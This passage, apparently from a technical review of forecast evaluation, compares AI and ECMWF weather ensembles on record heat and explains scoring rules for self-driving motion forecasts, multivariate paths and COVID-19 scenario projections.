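The AI ensembles forecast record heat better than ECMWF's ensemble did, and their probabilities were close to right. Records occurred 48% more often than the raw ECMWF ensemble predicted, while the corrected version predicted about 1.4 times as many records as occurred. The corrected version also missed the smallest share of records, as the forecaster's dilemma would suggest, since an ensemble that predicts too many records will miss few of them. It did much worse than both AI ensembles on the threshold-weighted score, which also counts false alarms.

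These averages include the July 2022 heatwave. On 19 July, the temperature in London exceeded all 50 members of the ECMWF forecasts made 36 and 12 hours ahead, but the AI ensembles, especially WeatherGen, gave substantial probability to temperatures near the observed one. For Brussels, they at first forecast temperatures that were too high.

These rankings depend on which dataset is treated as the truth. Not every grid point has a thermometer, so scorers compare forecasts with an analysis, a model's best reconstruction of the weather from observations. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues used the analysis from which ECMWF starts its own forecasts, which has 795,818 heat records for 2022. ERA5, the long historical reconstruction that Zhang and colleagues used for most of their tests, has 622,799. Only 317,268 records appear in both. When scored against ERA5, the two AI ensembles lost their advantage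 at the highest thresholds, and the raw ECMWF ensemble predicted records better than they did in forecasts valid at midnight UTC.

The AI models scored better than ECMWF's ensemble against readings from 5,778 weather stations. The researchers used the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability of a record and the result, 1 if it happened and 0 if not. WeatherNext 2 improved on ECMWF by 10% at three days ahead and 19% at three and a half days. WeatherGen improved on ECMWF by 7% and 16% at the same lead times. But 50% to 52% of station records were still above every member of the AI ensembles, compared with 62% to 63% for ECMWF's. A forecast for a grid cell about 25 km wide will often miss the hottest spot inside it.

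For record heat, the evidence now favours AI ensembles over the 2022 version of ECMWF's ensemble, which has since moved to a finer resolution. Evidence on other extremes is much thinner. Zhang and colleagues left out rain because ERA5's rainfall has large regional biases, and Wessel, Spuler and colleagues scored only temperature. In a May 2026 talk, Zhang and colleagues reported that results vary with the event. AI models predict tropical cyclone tracks better than physics-based models do, but predict intensity less well. Physics World reported that Zhang's group is now testing AI ensembles too.

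The summer of 2026 was the warmest on record in western Europe. In ECMWF's *Forecasting the European heatwaves of May to August 2026* (2026), Linus Magnusson compared weekly temperatures over France with the average of ECMWF's ensemble. Forecasts for the second week ahead predicted the timing of the first three heatwaves but missed the fourth, in August. Forecasts for the third week and beyond gave little indication of when each heatwave would come. Averaging smooths out the hottest members, so this comparison cannot show whether any of them reached the record temperatures. Four heatwaves are also too few to test whether forecast probabilities were accurate.

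## Motion forecasts for self-driving cars: scoring the best of several paths

Each member of a weather ensemble is a path through time, but the scores in the last section were computed for one place and one moment at a time. A self-driving car needs forecasts of whole paths. Before it turns across traffic, it must predict where an oncoming car could be over the next few seconds, and that car may go straight, turn or stop. Forecasting models therefore predict several paths for each road user, usually six. Public benchmarks compare these with the path the road user took.

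The two main benchmarks are Argoverse 2 and the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. *Argoverse 2* (2023) describes 250,000 scenes from six American cities. A model gets five seconds of each scene and forecasts the next six. In the Waymo dataset, it gets one second and forecasts the next eight. Both datasets favour difficult scenes. *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (2021), which introduced the Waymo dataset, tested a baseline that assumes vehicles keep their current speed and direction. The baseline's paths were 11 metres off on average and missed 95% of the time.

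### The nearest path and the miss rate

Let $x_{k,t}$ be the position on path $k$ at time step $t$, and $y_t$ the true position. Both benchmarks use two nearest-path errors:

$$\mathrm{minADE}=\min_k \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert x_{k,t}-y_t\rVert,\qquad \mathrm{minFDE}=\min_k \lVert x_{k,T}-y_T\rVert .$$

Minimum average displacement error (minADE) is the average distance between the true path and the forecast path that stayed closest to it. Minimum final displacement error (minFDE) is the distance between the true endpoint and the endpoint of the forecast path that finished closest to it.

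The miss rate is the share of cases in which no path came close enough. Argoverse 2 counts a miss when every path ends more than 2 metres from the true endpoint. Waymo sets separate limits for sideways errors, which may put a car in the wrong lane, and for errors along the direction of travel, which usually mean the predicted speed was wrong.

| Time ahead | Sideways limit | Limit along the direction of travel |
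|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 1 m | 2 m |
| 5 seconds | 1.8 m | 3.6 m |
| 8 seconds | 3 m | 6 m |

These limits apply in full to road users who start at more than 11 metres per second, about 40 km/h. They shrink steadily for slower ones, to half for anyone below 1.4 metres per second, roughly walking pace. Like a bank's count of exceptions, the miss rate ignores the size of a miss, so on Argoverse a path that ends 3 metres away counts the same as one that ends 50 metres away.

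### What the nearest error rewards

The hospital's five scenarios were 80, 95, 100, 108 and 130 arrivals. If 103 patients arrive, the nearest scenario is 100 and the error is 3. If 150 arrive, the nearest is 130 and the error is 20. The table shows how other sets score.

| Set | 103 arrive | 150 arrive |
|---|---|---|
| 80, 95, 100, 108, 130 | 3 | 20 |
| The same, plus 0 and 1,000 | 3 | 20 |
| 100 five times | 3 | 50 |
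| 50, 75, 100, 125, 150 | 3 | 0 |

Adding a scenario, however implausible, can't worsen the score, because only the closest one counts. Benchmarks therefore have to limit the number of scenarios. In Waymo's 2021 paper, minADE kept improving as the model offered more paths, whether or not the model could tell which of them were likely.

Fixing the number of scenarios makes the nearest error a more sensible score, because a wild scenario then takes the place of a useful one. For a forecaster who believes that arrivals follow a bell curve with mean 100 and standard deviation 15, the best five scenarios are about 78, 90, 100, 110 and 122. Under the weighted mean error, the best choice would be to put all five at 100. The nearest error therefore rewards variety, but it gives no credit for knowing how likely each scenario is. A forecaster who gives a car a 90% chance of turning left and one who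 gives it a 50% chance can submit the same two paths and get the same score.

A self-driving car has to act before it knows which forecast path is nearest to the real one. The best of six paths from *DONUT*, one of the leading models on Argoverse 2, has an endpoint error of 1.16 metres, but the model's most probable path has an error of 4.06 metres. According to *A Unified Framework for Trajectory Prediction with Explicit Planning and Reaction Decomposition* (2026), the most probable path misses 54% of the time, while all six paths miss 14% of the time.

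### Adding a term for probability

Argoverse 2 accepts at most six paths and ranks models by a score called brier-minFDE, as *Towards Consistent and Explainable Motion Prediction using Heterogeneous Graph Attention* (2024) explains. It adds a penalty to the nearest endpoint error:

$$\text{brier-minFDE}=\mathrm{minFDE}+(1-p)^2,$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the nearest path. If the hospital's five scenarios each have a probability of 0.2, the penalty is 0.64 and the scores become 3.64 and 20.64. The penalty never exceeds 1, so it hardly matters for a miss of 20 patients, but it matters a lot when the leading models' errors are just over a metre.

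Even with the penalty, a model can add decoy scenarios of 0 and 1,000 without worsening its score, by giving them a probability of zero. The penalty also doesn't always reward honest probabilities. Suppose a car will go straight with a probability of 50%, left with 30% and right with 20%, and the model has an exact path for each. Honest probabilities give an average penalty of 0.400, but reporting 61%, 36% and 3% lowers it to 0.387. The full Brier score would also add the squares of the probabilities on the other two paths, and honest probabilities would then give the lowest average penalty. With only two possible paths, the shorter penalty is enough, because one probability determines the other.

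Waymo ranks models by Soft mAP, with the miss rate as a secondary measure. According to its *Motion Prediction* page, Waymo sorts all the forecast paths by the model's confidence in them and works down the list. At each point it records what share of the paths so far were matches (precision) and what share of road users already have a match (recall). The area under the precision-recall curve is the average precision, which is 1 for a perfect model. A path that misses lowers the average precision more if the model was confident in that path. Waymo calculates average precision separately for eight kinds of movement, from driving straight to making a U-turn, and averages the results, so rare manoeuvres count as much as common ones. "Soft" means that further matching paths for the same road user are ignored instead of counting as errors.

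Average precision depends only on the order of the model's confidences, so it doesn't measure calibration in the sense used here, although Waymo's 2021 paper presents it as a calibration measure. Halving every confidence would leave the score unchanged, but a planner that used the confidences as probabilities would make very different decisions.

### The leading scores in 2026

*A Unified Framework for Trajectory Prediction with Explicit Planning and Reaction Decomposition* reported in August 2026 that the official Argoverse 2 leaderboard no longer took submissions. The figures below are for single models on the test set and come from *MoCAR* (Xu, Cheng and Sester, 2026). The probability penalty is the last column minus the first.

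| Model | Nearest endpoint error (m) | Miss rate | Probability penalty | brier-minFDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DONUT | 1.16 | 14% | 0.63 | 1.79 |
| MoCAR | 1.17 | 13% | 0.66 | 1.83 |
| DeMo | 1.17 | 13% | 0.67 | 1.84 |
| QCNet | 1.29 | 16% | 0.62 | 1.91 |
| MTR | 1.44 | 15% | 0.54 | 1.98 |

The top three are within a centimetre of each other on distance, so the probability penalty decides their order. A model that gave each of its six paths the same probability would have a penalty of 0.69. The leaders do only slightly better, so their probabilities give a planner little information. Their penalties may be this high partly because several of their paths follow the same lane at slightly different speeds, so no single path is very likely to finish nearest. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they tested their model's probabilities only for ranking paths, and that nobody has tested whether the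 probabilities are suitable for planning.

The averages also don't show how well the forecasts do in the hardest cases. MoCAR missed 28% of the time on 3,007 validation scenes in which the road user turned by at least 45 degrees, and 12% of the time on the rest.

Waymo's leaderboards are still open, although the company is not holding formal contests in 2026, according to its *Challenges* page. These test results come from *Mode-as-Sequence* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) and, for the UniMotion model, from *UniMotion* (2026).

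| Entry | Soft mAP | Miss rate | Nearest endpoint error (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTR v3, several models combined, with lidar | 0.497 | 11.0% | 1.11 |
| ModeSeq, several models combined | 0.474 | 12.0% | 1.18 |
| RMP Ensemble | 0.473 | 11.1% | 1.13 |
| UniMotion | 0.464 | 11.6% | 1.16 |
| ModeSeq, single model | 0.449 | 12.4% | 1.08 |

The single ModeSeq model has the best nearest error and the worst Soft mAP. The same trade-off appears in training. Most of these models are trained with a winner-takes-all rule, which corrects only the path nearest the truth. Zhou and colleagues argue that this leads to near-duplicate paths and confidences that hardly distinguish them. Their alternative orders a model's paths and rewards the earliest one that is close enough. On validation data, it raised Soft mAP from 0.414 to 0.423 but also raised the nearest endpoint error from 1.15 to 1.19 metres.

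### Scoring the whole path at once

An endpoint error ignores how a road user got there. The CRPS can judge a whole path if one replaces the distance between two numbers with the distance between two paths. This gives the energy score:

$$\mathrm{ES}=\sum_i w_i\lVert x_i-y\rVert-\frac12\sum_i\sum_j w_iw_j\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert .$$

Here $\lVert x_i-y\rVert$ is the square root of the sum of the squared gaps between $x_i$ and $y$ over all time steps. For a single time step, the energy score is the CRPS. It is also proper, and it penalizes a wild path in proportion to the path's weight.

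The energy score is not very sensitive to wrong links between time steps. Suppose arrivals on Friday and Saturday each follow a bell curve with mean 100 and standard deviation 15, and the two days have a correlation of 0.8. A forecaster gets each day's distribution right but treats the days as unrelated. Their CRPS on each day is as good as the correct forecast's. Their expected energy score is 13.0, against 12.6 for the correct forecast, so ignoring a very strong link worsens their score by only 3%. Over a few dozen weekends, luck could easily hide a difference that small.

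The variogram score, which Scheuerer and Hamill proposed in 2015, looks at the links directly. For each pair of time steps, it compares the gap that the forecast implies with the gap that occurred:

$$\mathrm{VS}=\sum_{s<t} w_{st}\Bigl(\mathbb{E}\,|X_s-X_t|^p-|y_s-y_t|^p\Bigr)^2 .$$

The expectation is the weighted average over the scenarios, $w_{st}$ is the weight for each pair, and the scorer chooses the power $p$. With $p=1$, the forecaster who treats the two days as unrelated has an expected variogram score 3.7 times that of the correct forecaster. They expect Friday and Saturday to differ by 17 patients on average, but the true average is 7.6.

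However, the variogram score cannot distinguish two forecasts that differ only by a constant bias, as Pic, Dombry and colleagues (2024) point out in *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation*. A forecast that is 50 patients too high on both days gets the same score as an otherwise identical forecast with no bias. The variogram score is therefore best used with the energy score or the daily CRPS.

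It also matters how road users' paths depend on each other. When two cars approach a narrow bridge, each may wait or go. Scoring each car's nearest path separately would reward a model that had both cars waiting forever or both going at once. In Waymo's interaction benchmark, each forecast is a joint future for the pair, and it matches only if both road users are within the limits in that same future. The winner of the 2025 contest, a version of ModeSeq, still had a miss rate of 38%.

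### Scoring the peak

People who plan for electricity demand, river levels or epidemics often care most about the peak. Hospitals, for example, need to know when an epidemic wave will peak and how high. Forecast ranges that are correct for each hour don't provide this information. Suppose the 95% quantile of a hospital's arrivals is 20 in every hour of the day. With these same hourly ranges, the busiest hour exceeds 20 on 71% of days if the hours are independent, but on 5% of days if the hours always exceed 20 together.

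Timing causes a similar problem. Suppose a football match will end during one of five evening hours, each equally likely. Forty patients will arrive in that hour and 10 in each of the other hours. The median for every hour is 10, so a line through the hourly medians shows an evening with no surge, which cannot happen. The table gives the scores of four forecasts when the surge comes in the third hour. The variogram score uses $p=1$ and equal weights.

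| Forecast | Hourly CRPS, summed | Energy score | Variogram score | CRPS of the peak's size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five paths, each with the surge in a different hour | 24 | 17.0 | 2,160 | 0 |
| One path at 40 all evening, four at 10 | 24 | 25.3 | 3,600 | 19.2 |
| A single path with the surge one hour late | 60 | 42.4 | 5,400 | 0 |
| A single path at 10 all evening | 30 | 30.0 | 3,600 | 30 |

The first two forecasts have the same set of values in each hour, so their hourly CRPS is the same. The energy and variogram scores both rank the first forecast, which is the correct one, above the second. But all three scores rank a forecast with the surge an hour late below one with no surge, because the late forecast is penalized twice, once for predicting a surge in the wrong hour and again for missing it in the right one. A forecaster who can give only one path would score better by leaving the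 peak out.

The remedy is to take the highest value from each path and from the outcome, then apply the CRPS to those peaks. Pic and colleagues call this the transformation principle: a proper score stays proper when the same function is first applied to both the forecast and the outcome. The late surge then gets a perfect score for the size of its peak. A separate CRPS for the hour of the peak gives it an error of one hour, compared with 0.4 for the set of five paths. A path that stays level has no single peak hour, so the scorer has to decide in advance how to treat ties.

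The hospital can weight the two scores according to its needs. If it can call in extra staff at short notice, the size matters more than the hour.

### Learning paths and their probabilities together

Most forecasting models that produce paths draw them at random and weight them equally. Dai and colleagues instead trained a deliberately simple model, TimePrism, to output a fixed list of paths with a probability for each. It splits the recent past into a smooth trend and a seasonal remainder. One linear layer turns the trend into 25 possible future trends, and another turns the remainder into 25 seasonal patterns. Adding every trend to every pattern gives 625 paths, and a third layer assigns their probabilities.

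Training uses a relaxed form of winner-takes-all. The path nearest to the outcome moves closer to it, and the probability layer learns to give that path more weight. Minimizing the nearest path's error alone would not train the probabilities.

They compared TimePrism with seven other models on five standard datasets, using the weighted CRPS and a nearest-path error they call distortion. Distortion is the root mean squared error of the best path in the set. Lower is better for both measures.

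| Dataset | CRPS, TimePrism | CRPS, best rival | Distortion, TimePrism | Distortion, best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 0.133 | 0.232 | 0.211 | 0.607 |
| Exchange rates | 0.468 | 0.648 | 0.595 | 0.873 |
| Solar power | 0.085 | 0.236 | 0.101 | 0.462 |
| Road traffic | 0.111 | 0.162 | 0.144 | 0.454 |
| Wikipedia | 0.506 | 0.484 | 1.04 | 1.26 |

TimePrism came first in nine of the ten comparisons. TACTiS-2, one of the strongest rivals, needed about 2,000 times as many operations as TimePrism to draw 100 samples.

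The distortion comparison favors TimePrism, because it had 625 chances to come close and the sampling models had 100. The CRPS comparison is fairer, since using 100 random draws instead of the full distribution worsens the score by only about 1%. A version of TimePrism with only 16 paths still beat every rival on three of the five datasets for each measure.

With just one path, TimePrism already beat every rival, with a CRPS of 0.199 on solar power and 0.596 on exchange rates, so part of its lead doesn't come from using many scenarios. A plain linear forecast evidently suits those datasets. Going from one path to 625 cut the CRPS by 57% on solar power and 21% on exchange rates, so the extra paths and their probabilities also helped.

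Neither measure tests whether a path's positions are consistent over time. Dai and colleagues write their CRPS as an energy score, but they define the distance between two paths as the sum of the absolute differences at each time step. This makes the score the sum of the separate CRPS values for each step, so, like the daily CRPS in ECMWF's river example, it doesn't measure how the steps are related. The ordinary energy score, a variogram score or a score for the daily peak would test whether the learned paths are realistic.

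## COVID-19 scenario projections: scoring futures that depend on assumptions

The paths in a motion forecast are competing predictions of the route a car will take. Epidemiologists also publish several projections at once, but each under different assumptions. One might show hospital admissions if most older people take a new vaccine, and another if few do. At most one set of assumptions comes true, and usually none matches events exactly.

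A scenario projection can still contain probabilities, such as a 95% chance of 50 to 70 admissions a week if vaccination is high and no new variant appears. Sherratt, Srivastava and colleagues (2024) stress in *Characterising information gains and losses when collecting multiple epidemic model outputs* that such probabilities hold only under the scenario's assumptions, and that the modellers give no probability for those assumptions. The earlier scores can't be used directly, because the CRPS needs a weight for each scenario and a 95% range should cover 95% of outcomes only if its assumptions hold.

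### The Scenario Modeling Hub

Researchers formed the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub in December 2020, eight months after the Forecast Hub began collecting forecasts. Until April 2023, the Scenario Modeling Hub produced projections several months ahead to guide planning when uncertainty was high (Loo, Howerton and colleagues, *The US COVID-19 and Influenza Scenario Modeling Hubs*). *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* (Howerton, Contamin and colleagues, 2023) examines the 14 rounds of projections that the Hub published between February 2021 and November 2022.

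Almost every round had four scenarios, which combined two levels of one assumption with two levels of another. In Round 12, which dealt with the Omicron wave of early 2022, the teams assumed that Omicron raised the risk of infection for people with existing immunity by either 50% or 80%, and that it lowered the risk of hospitalisation and death by either 30% or 70% compared with Delta (Bay, St-Onge et al., 2024, *Ensemble2*).

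Between four and nine teams took part in each round. Each team ran all four scenarios through its own model and submitted 23 quantiles for weekly cases, hospitalisations and deaths, from 12 to 52 weeks ahead. For each possible value, the Hub averaged the teams' probabilities that the outcome would fall below it, leaving out the highest and lowest probabilities. When teams disagree, this method produces wider ranges than the Forecast Hub's method of taking the median of each quantile.

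### How the scenarios compared with reality

Howerton and colleagues first checked the scenario assumptions against data, which existed for 19 of the 28 pairs of assumed levels. In 14 of those 19 pairs, the true value lay between the two levels for most of the period.

New variants were the main reason the scenarios' assumptions turned out wrong. In 7 of the 14 rounds, a variant that the scenarios had not included became dominant, on average 22 weeks (median 16) into the projection. The Hub also took about five weeks to publish results after agreeing on the scenarios. In Round 10, Omicron arrived during those weeks, and the Hub never released that round's projections.

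Howerton and colleagues evaluated the models using only projections whose assumptions were close to reality. They dropped the 79 of 400 weeks that came after an unforeseen variant passed 50% prevalence. For the remaining weeks, they chose the scenario whose assumptions best matched vaccination records and later estimates of each variant's properties. When the data could not distinguish between two scenarios, they kept both. This left about 31% of all projected weeks, counting each scenario's weeks separately.

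The table gives the results for those weeks. The last two columns show the Hub's weighted interval score divided by another method's, so a number below 1 means the Hub did better.

| Weekly number | Coverage of Hub's 95% range | Median coverage of single models | Score against naive model | Score against four-week forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 79% | 40% | 0.54 | 1.48 |
| Hospitalisations | 80% | 42% | 0.61 | 1.41 |
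| Deaths | 78% | 42% | 0.42 | 2.04 |

About a fifth of outcomes fell outside the Hub's 95% ranges, four times the expected share, even though the scenario assumptions were roughly right. The individual models were far more overconfident.

The naive model assumed that numbers would stay at their starting level, so beating it over several months is a modest achievement. The four-week forecast came from the Forecast Hub's ensemble, which had data up to four weeks before each date, while the scenario teams had to project months ahead. But the scenario teams had an advantage over forecasters, as Howerton and colleagues acknowledge, because the evaluators picked the best-matching scenario afterwards.

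The projections were weakest when the epidemic was growing, which is when hospitals most need a warning. The Hub's median correctly identified only 24% of the rises in cases, hospitalisations and deaths.

The Hub's projections varied in quality even when their assumptions were sound. In Rounds 6 and 7, the Delta variant's true transmissibility lay between the two assumed levels, yet the Hub's scores were the worst of any period. Howerton and colleagues suggest this was because vaccine protection faded unexpectedly fast and people changed their behaviour when cases fell in early summer. In Rounds 11 and 12, the assumptions about Omicron also held, and the Hub scored better than even the four-week forecast for cases and hospitalisations.

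The best-matched scenarios scored best in only 24 of 42 comparisons, one for each of the three weekly numbers in each round. In the other 18, projections with worse assumptions, or from weeks after an unforeseen variant had taken over, came closer to the truth, so some projections must have been right for the wrong reasons.

### Wrong assumptions and a wrong model

Suppose a hospital asks two teams how many COVID-19 patients it will admit in the worst week of winter. The example is invented, so the table can include the true number under each set of assumptions, which nobody can observe in real life.

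| Assumptions | True admissions if they hold | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|---|
| High vaccination, no new variant | 60 | 60 | 90 |
| Low vaccination, no new variant | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| High vaccination, new variant | 140 | 140 | 110 |
| Low vaccination, new variant | 200 | 200 | 120 |

Vaccination turns out to be low, no new variant appears, and the hospital admits 100 patients. The mean error over all four scenarios is 45 for Team A and 10 for Team B. But Team A's model is perfect, and its error comes entirely from comparing the other three projections with an outcome under conditions they did not assume. Team B's model hardly responds to vaccination or variants, and its projections are 35 away from the true values on average. Team B gets the lower mean error because its four projections are similar, just as the forecaster who wrote down 100 five times did.

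Scoring only the scenario that came true does not settle the matter either, because both teams projected 100 for it.

Howerton and Lessler (2025), in *Assessing model error in counterfactual worlds*, split the gap between a projection and the outcome into two parts. Let $P_i$ be the projection for scenario $i$, $y$ the outcome, and $Y_i$ what would have happened if the assumptions of scenario $i$ had held. Then

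$$P_i-y=(P_i-Y_i)+(Y_i-y).$$

The first bracket is the model's error and the second is the error in the assumptions. For Team B's last scenario, the gap is 120 − 100 = 20, the sum of a model error of −80 and an assumption error of +100. Howerton and Lessler recommend also reporting the sum of the two errors' absolute values, here 180, because errors with opposite signs can cancel in the gap.

They argue that the model's error matters most, because people base decisions on the modelled scenarios. If the hospital used Team B's projections to decide whether to pay for a vaccination campaign, it would expect the campaign to prevent 10 admissions in the worst week. The true figure is 40 without a new variant and 60 with one.

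Whether an error is attributed to the scenario assumptions or to the models depends on what the scenarios specify. The Delta rounds varied transmissibility and vaccination, but not how fast vaccine protection would fade. An evaluator could treat fading protection as a missing assumption or as a fault in the models. Howerton and Lessler advise settling such questions when designing the scenarios. Otherwise, evaluators could choose the answer that makes the models look better.

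### Estimating what would have happened

A real evaluator does not have the column of true admissions. *What Lessons can Be Learned From the Management of the COVID-19 Pandemic?* (2025) objects that governments acted on projections of what would happen without new policies, while modellers typically did not project what would happen with them. Once the policies were in place, nobody could test the projections, which the paper calls "non-falsifiable". This objection is fair for one projection for one country. When a model covers many places that ended up with different conditions, evaluators have more evidence, and Howerton and Lessler compare three approaches.

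The simplest approach is to score only the scenarios whose assumptions came close to reality, as the Hub's evaluation did. This assumes that any remaining difference between the assumptions and reality has no effect on the outcome. If the evaluator defines "close" loosely, errors caused by wrong assumptions count against the models, but a strict definition may leave nothing to score. Either way, the scores provide little information about the scenarios that were far from reality.

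Another approach is for each team to rerun its model after the season, using the vaccination rate that each state actually reached. The evaluator compares the new projections with what happened in each state, fits a smooth curve showing how the error varies with the vaccination rate, and uses the curve to estimate the error at the rates in the original scenarios. This assumes that a state's vaccination rate is unrelated to the model's other errors there. It also assumes that the teams don't use anything they have learned since their original projections, although they have a strong incentive to do so.

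The last approach estimates the missing outcomes. The evaluator fits a curve to the actual outcomes across states, such as total hospitalisations against vaccination rate, and uses it to estimate what each state would have seen at the rates in the scenarios. The evaluator then compares these estimates with the original projections to get the model's error, without rerunning the model. Climate scientists have checked old temperature projections in a similar way. However, a badly fitted curve distorts the estimated errors, and a simple curve may miss effects such as herd immunity, where high vaccination also protects unvaccinated people.

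Howerton and Lessler tested the approaches on simulated epidemics in 50 locations. The true vaccination rate in each location was a random number between 30% and 50%, and several imperfect models projected the size of the epidemic if 30% or 50% of people were vaccinated.

Scoring the scenario nearer to the true vaccination rate gave biased results. That scenario was about 5 percentage points off on average, and the true rate was never below 30% or above 50%. Epidemics were therefore smaller than they would have been at 30% vaccination and larger than at 50%, so even a perfect model would have looked too pessimistic in the 30% scenario and too optimistic in the 50% scenario.

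The other two approaches were more accurate. In 14 of 20 comparisons, one for each model in each scenario, a statistical test could not distinguish the spread of errors obtained by rerunning the models from the true spread. The same was true of estimating the outcomes in 10 comparisons. Estimating the outcomes worked well only when the evaluator also knew how fast the disease spread in each location. Without that information, the range of possible errors was far too wide.

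Howerton and Lessler still recommend estimating the outcomes in most cases, and using both methods where possible. This is reasonable even though rerunning did better in the test, because the simulation assumed that every team reran its model honestly and exactly. The simulation also made the task easier for both methods, because the models had nearly the same structure as the simulated disease and the evaluator knew the true rate of spread in each place.

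*Integrating adaptive human behavior into epidemic models with large language models* tests a model under the policies actually adopted in the autumn of 2020. The researchers gave the model these policies, but no later data on hospital admissions, and made projections from 13 successive weeks. The projections turned downward around the second national lockdown, as admissions did, but at the longest horizon they tended to overstate how much the policies reduced admissions. The test covers only the real policies, although the study was mainly about alternative ones.

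### Pooling the scenarios into one forecast

Bay, St-Onge and colleagues merged the four scenarios into a single forecast to avoid having to choose the most realistic one. They took the median across scenarios at each quantile, which with four scenarios is the average of the middle two values, and scored the result like any other forecast.

Scenarios were pooled into a single forecast for each of ten Hub rounds. In Round 12, the 95% range of the forecast pooled from the Hub's combined projections covered 94% of outcomes, while the ranges pooled from individual models' scenarios covered between 19% and 86%. Calibration was good in most other rounds, but not in the two Delta rounds, when even the pessimistic scenarios were too low.

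For deaths, the typical score was 6% to 13% better than a naive baseline's, depending on how the Hub's models were combined, and about 40% worse than the four-week forecast's. The advantage over the baseline was much smaller than in the earlier evaluation, partly because this baseline was updated every week.

A single forecast is convenient for a planner who needs to order beds or medicines, but pooling has two drawbacks. It gives the scenarios equal influence, although their designers never called them equally likely, and it discards the extremes. If the 97.5% quantiles of Team A's four scenarios were 75, 120, 165 and 235 admissions, the pooled quantile would be 142.5, far below the 200 admissions that a winter with low vaccination and a new variant would bring.

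When Sherratt and colleagues combined several models' projections of COVID-19 cases in Spain, the top of the 98% range averaged 173 weekly cases per 100,000 people if they took the median of the models' quantiles, and 1,016 if they pooled all the simulated paths. Bay and colleagues justify the median by arguing that the scenarios were meant to bracket reality, so the truth should lie between them. When the scenarios have a different aim, they suggest averaging probabilities instead.

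Pooling does not remove hindsight entirely, either, because Bay and colleagues also left out the weeks after unforeseen variants had taken over. Their results therefore do not show how the pooled forecasts would have performed when the assumptions failed completely.

Sherratt and colleagues pooled the paths from all scenarios in the European COVID-19 Scenario Hub's projections for Belgium, the Netherlands and Spain, and gave less weight to paths with a larger mean error against the observations so far. The weighted forecasts typically scored only 1% better than unweighted ones. Weights based on all 31 weeks of data improved the score by 23%, but there was almost no later data to test them on. A path can also get a high weight because its wrong assumptions and its model's errors happen to cancel, and it may not keep matching the observations for long.

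### Scoring influenza paths

The Hub's influenza projections moved from quantiles to whole paths in the 2023/24 season. Six scenarios combined high, normal or low vaccination with one of two dominant strains, H3N2 or H1N1. Each team submitted 100 simulated paths per scenario and location. *Evaluation of stochastic trajectory-based epidemic models using the energy score* (Bay, Mu and colleagues, 2025) judged the projections with the energy score, which compares whole paths.

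They first simulated epidemics with a standard model, then shuffled the values between paths at each time step, which made the paths jump around unrealistically. The weighted interval score stayed the same, as the daily CRPS did in ECMWF's river example, and the energy score was only 11% worse.

The two scores ranked the models similarly on the real projections, with an average rank correlation of 0.87 and identical rankings in about half of the cases. The combined paths of all the models scored best in the three H1N1 scenarios, and H1N1 was the dominant strain that season. The energy score was therefore better under the right assumption about the strain, but it still includes error from both the assumptions and the model. Under H1N1 and normal vaccination, the combined paths beat a naive baseline in 24 locations and lost in 27, though the baseline received new data every week and the teams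 had to project the whole season in advance.

### When an exceedance penalty is fair

Whether to penalize a set of scenarios for missing an extreme depends on the set's intended purpose. *Scenario design for infectious disease projections* (Runge, Shea and colleagues, 2024) lists six purposes, including forecasting, scanning for threats and making decisions.

An exceedance penalty is fair when the set is meant to cover the range of what may happen. The CDC, for example, used four scenarios that varied vaccine impact and existing immunity to consider possible courses of the 2022/23 influenza season, according to *Responding to the Return of Influenza in the United States* (2024). A hospital that plans for such a range suffers if the season is worse than every scenario, whether the cause is a bad assumption or a bad model, so the two errors don't need to be separated. If a new variant brought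 260 patients to the invented hospital, Team A's set would have an exceedance of 60 and Team B's 140, so Team B would deserve the larger penalty.

The scorer has to announce the penalty in advance because the scenarios come without probabilities, and the penalty determines which quantile the highest scenario should represent. With four equally weighted scenarios and a penalty of 4.5 for each patient above the highest one, a forecaster gets the best expected score by placing that scenario at the 95% quantile. If each scenario comes with its own quantiles, the scorer also has to specify whether the upper edge of the set is the highest median or the top of the highest range.

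The same penalty is unfair when the set compares policies. Suppose Team A had made only two projections, 60 admissions with a vaccination campaign and 100 without one, both assuming no new variant. A new variant then appears, there is no campaign, and the hospital admits 200 patients. The exceedance is 100, although both projections were exactly right under their assumptions. A team that expected the penalty could avoid it by adding a policy nobody was considering, such as closing every vaccination clinic, just to raise its highest projection.

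A fairer way to test such a set is to score the difference between its scenarios. Team A projected that the campaign would prevent 40 admissions, and an evaluator could compare this projection with an estimate from hospitals whose areas had different vaccination rates. Wrong assumptions can still affect the difference, since the campaign would have prevented 60 admissions once the variant arrived. Howerton and colleagues say their evaluation did not directly assess the Hub's projections as comparisons of policies or as a guide to planning for surges.

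Many scenario sets combine policy choices with uncertainties. Round 9 of the Hub, for example, combined whether to vaccinate children with whether a new variant would appear. The penalty should then be calculated using only the scenarios for the policy that was adopted. For the invented hospital, Team A's range without a campaign is 100 to 200 admissions. If the hospital runs no campaign and 80 patients come, the outcome is 20 below that range. The whole set ranges from 60 to 200, so using all the scenarios would give no penalty.
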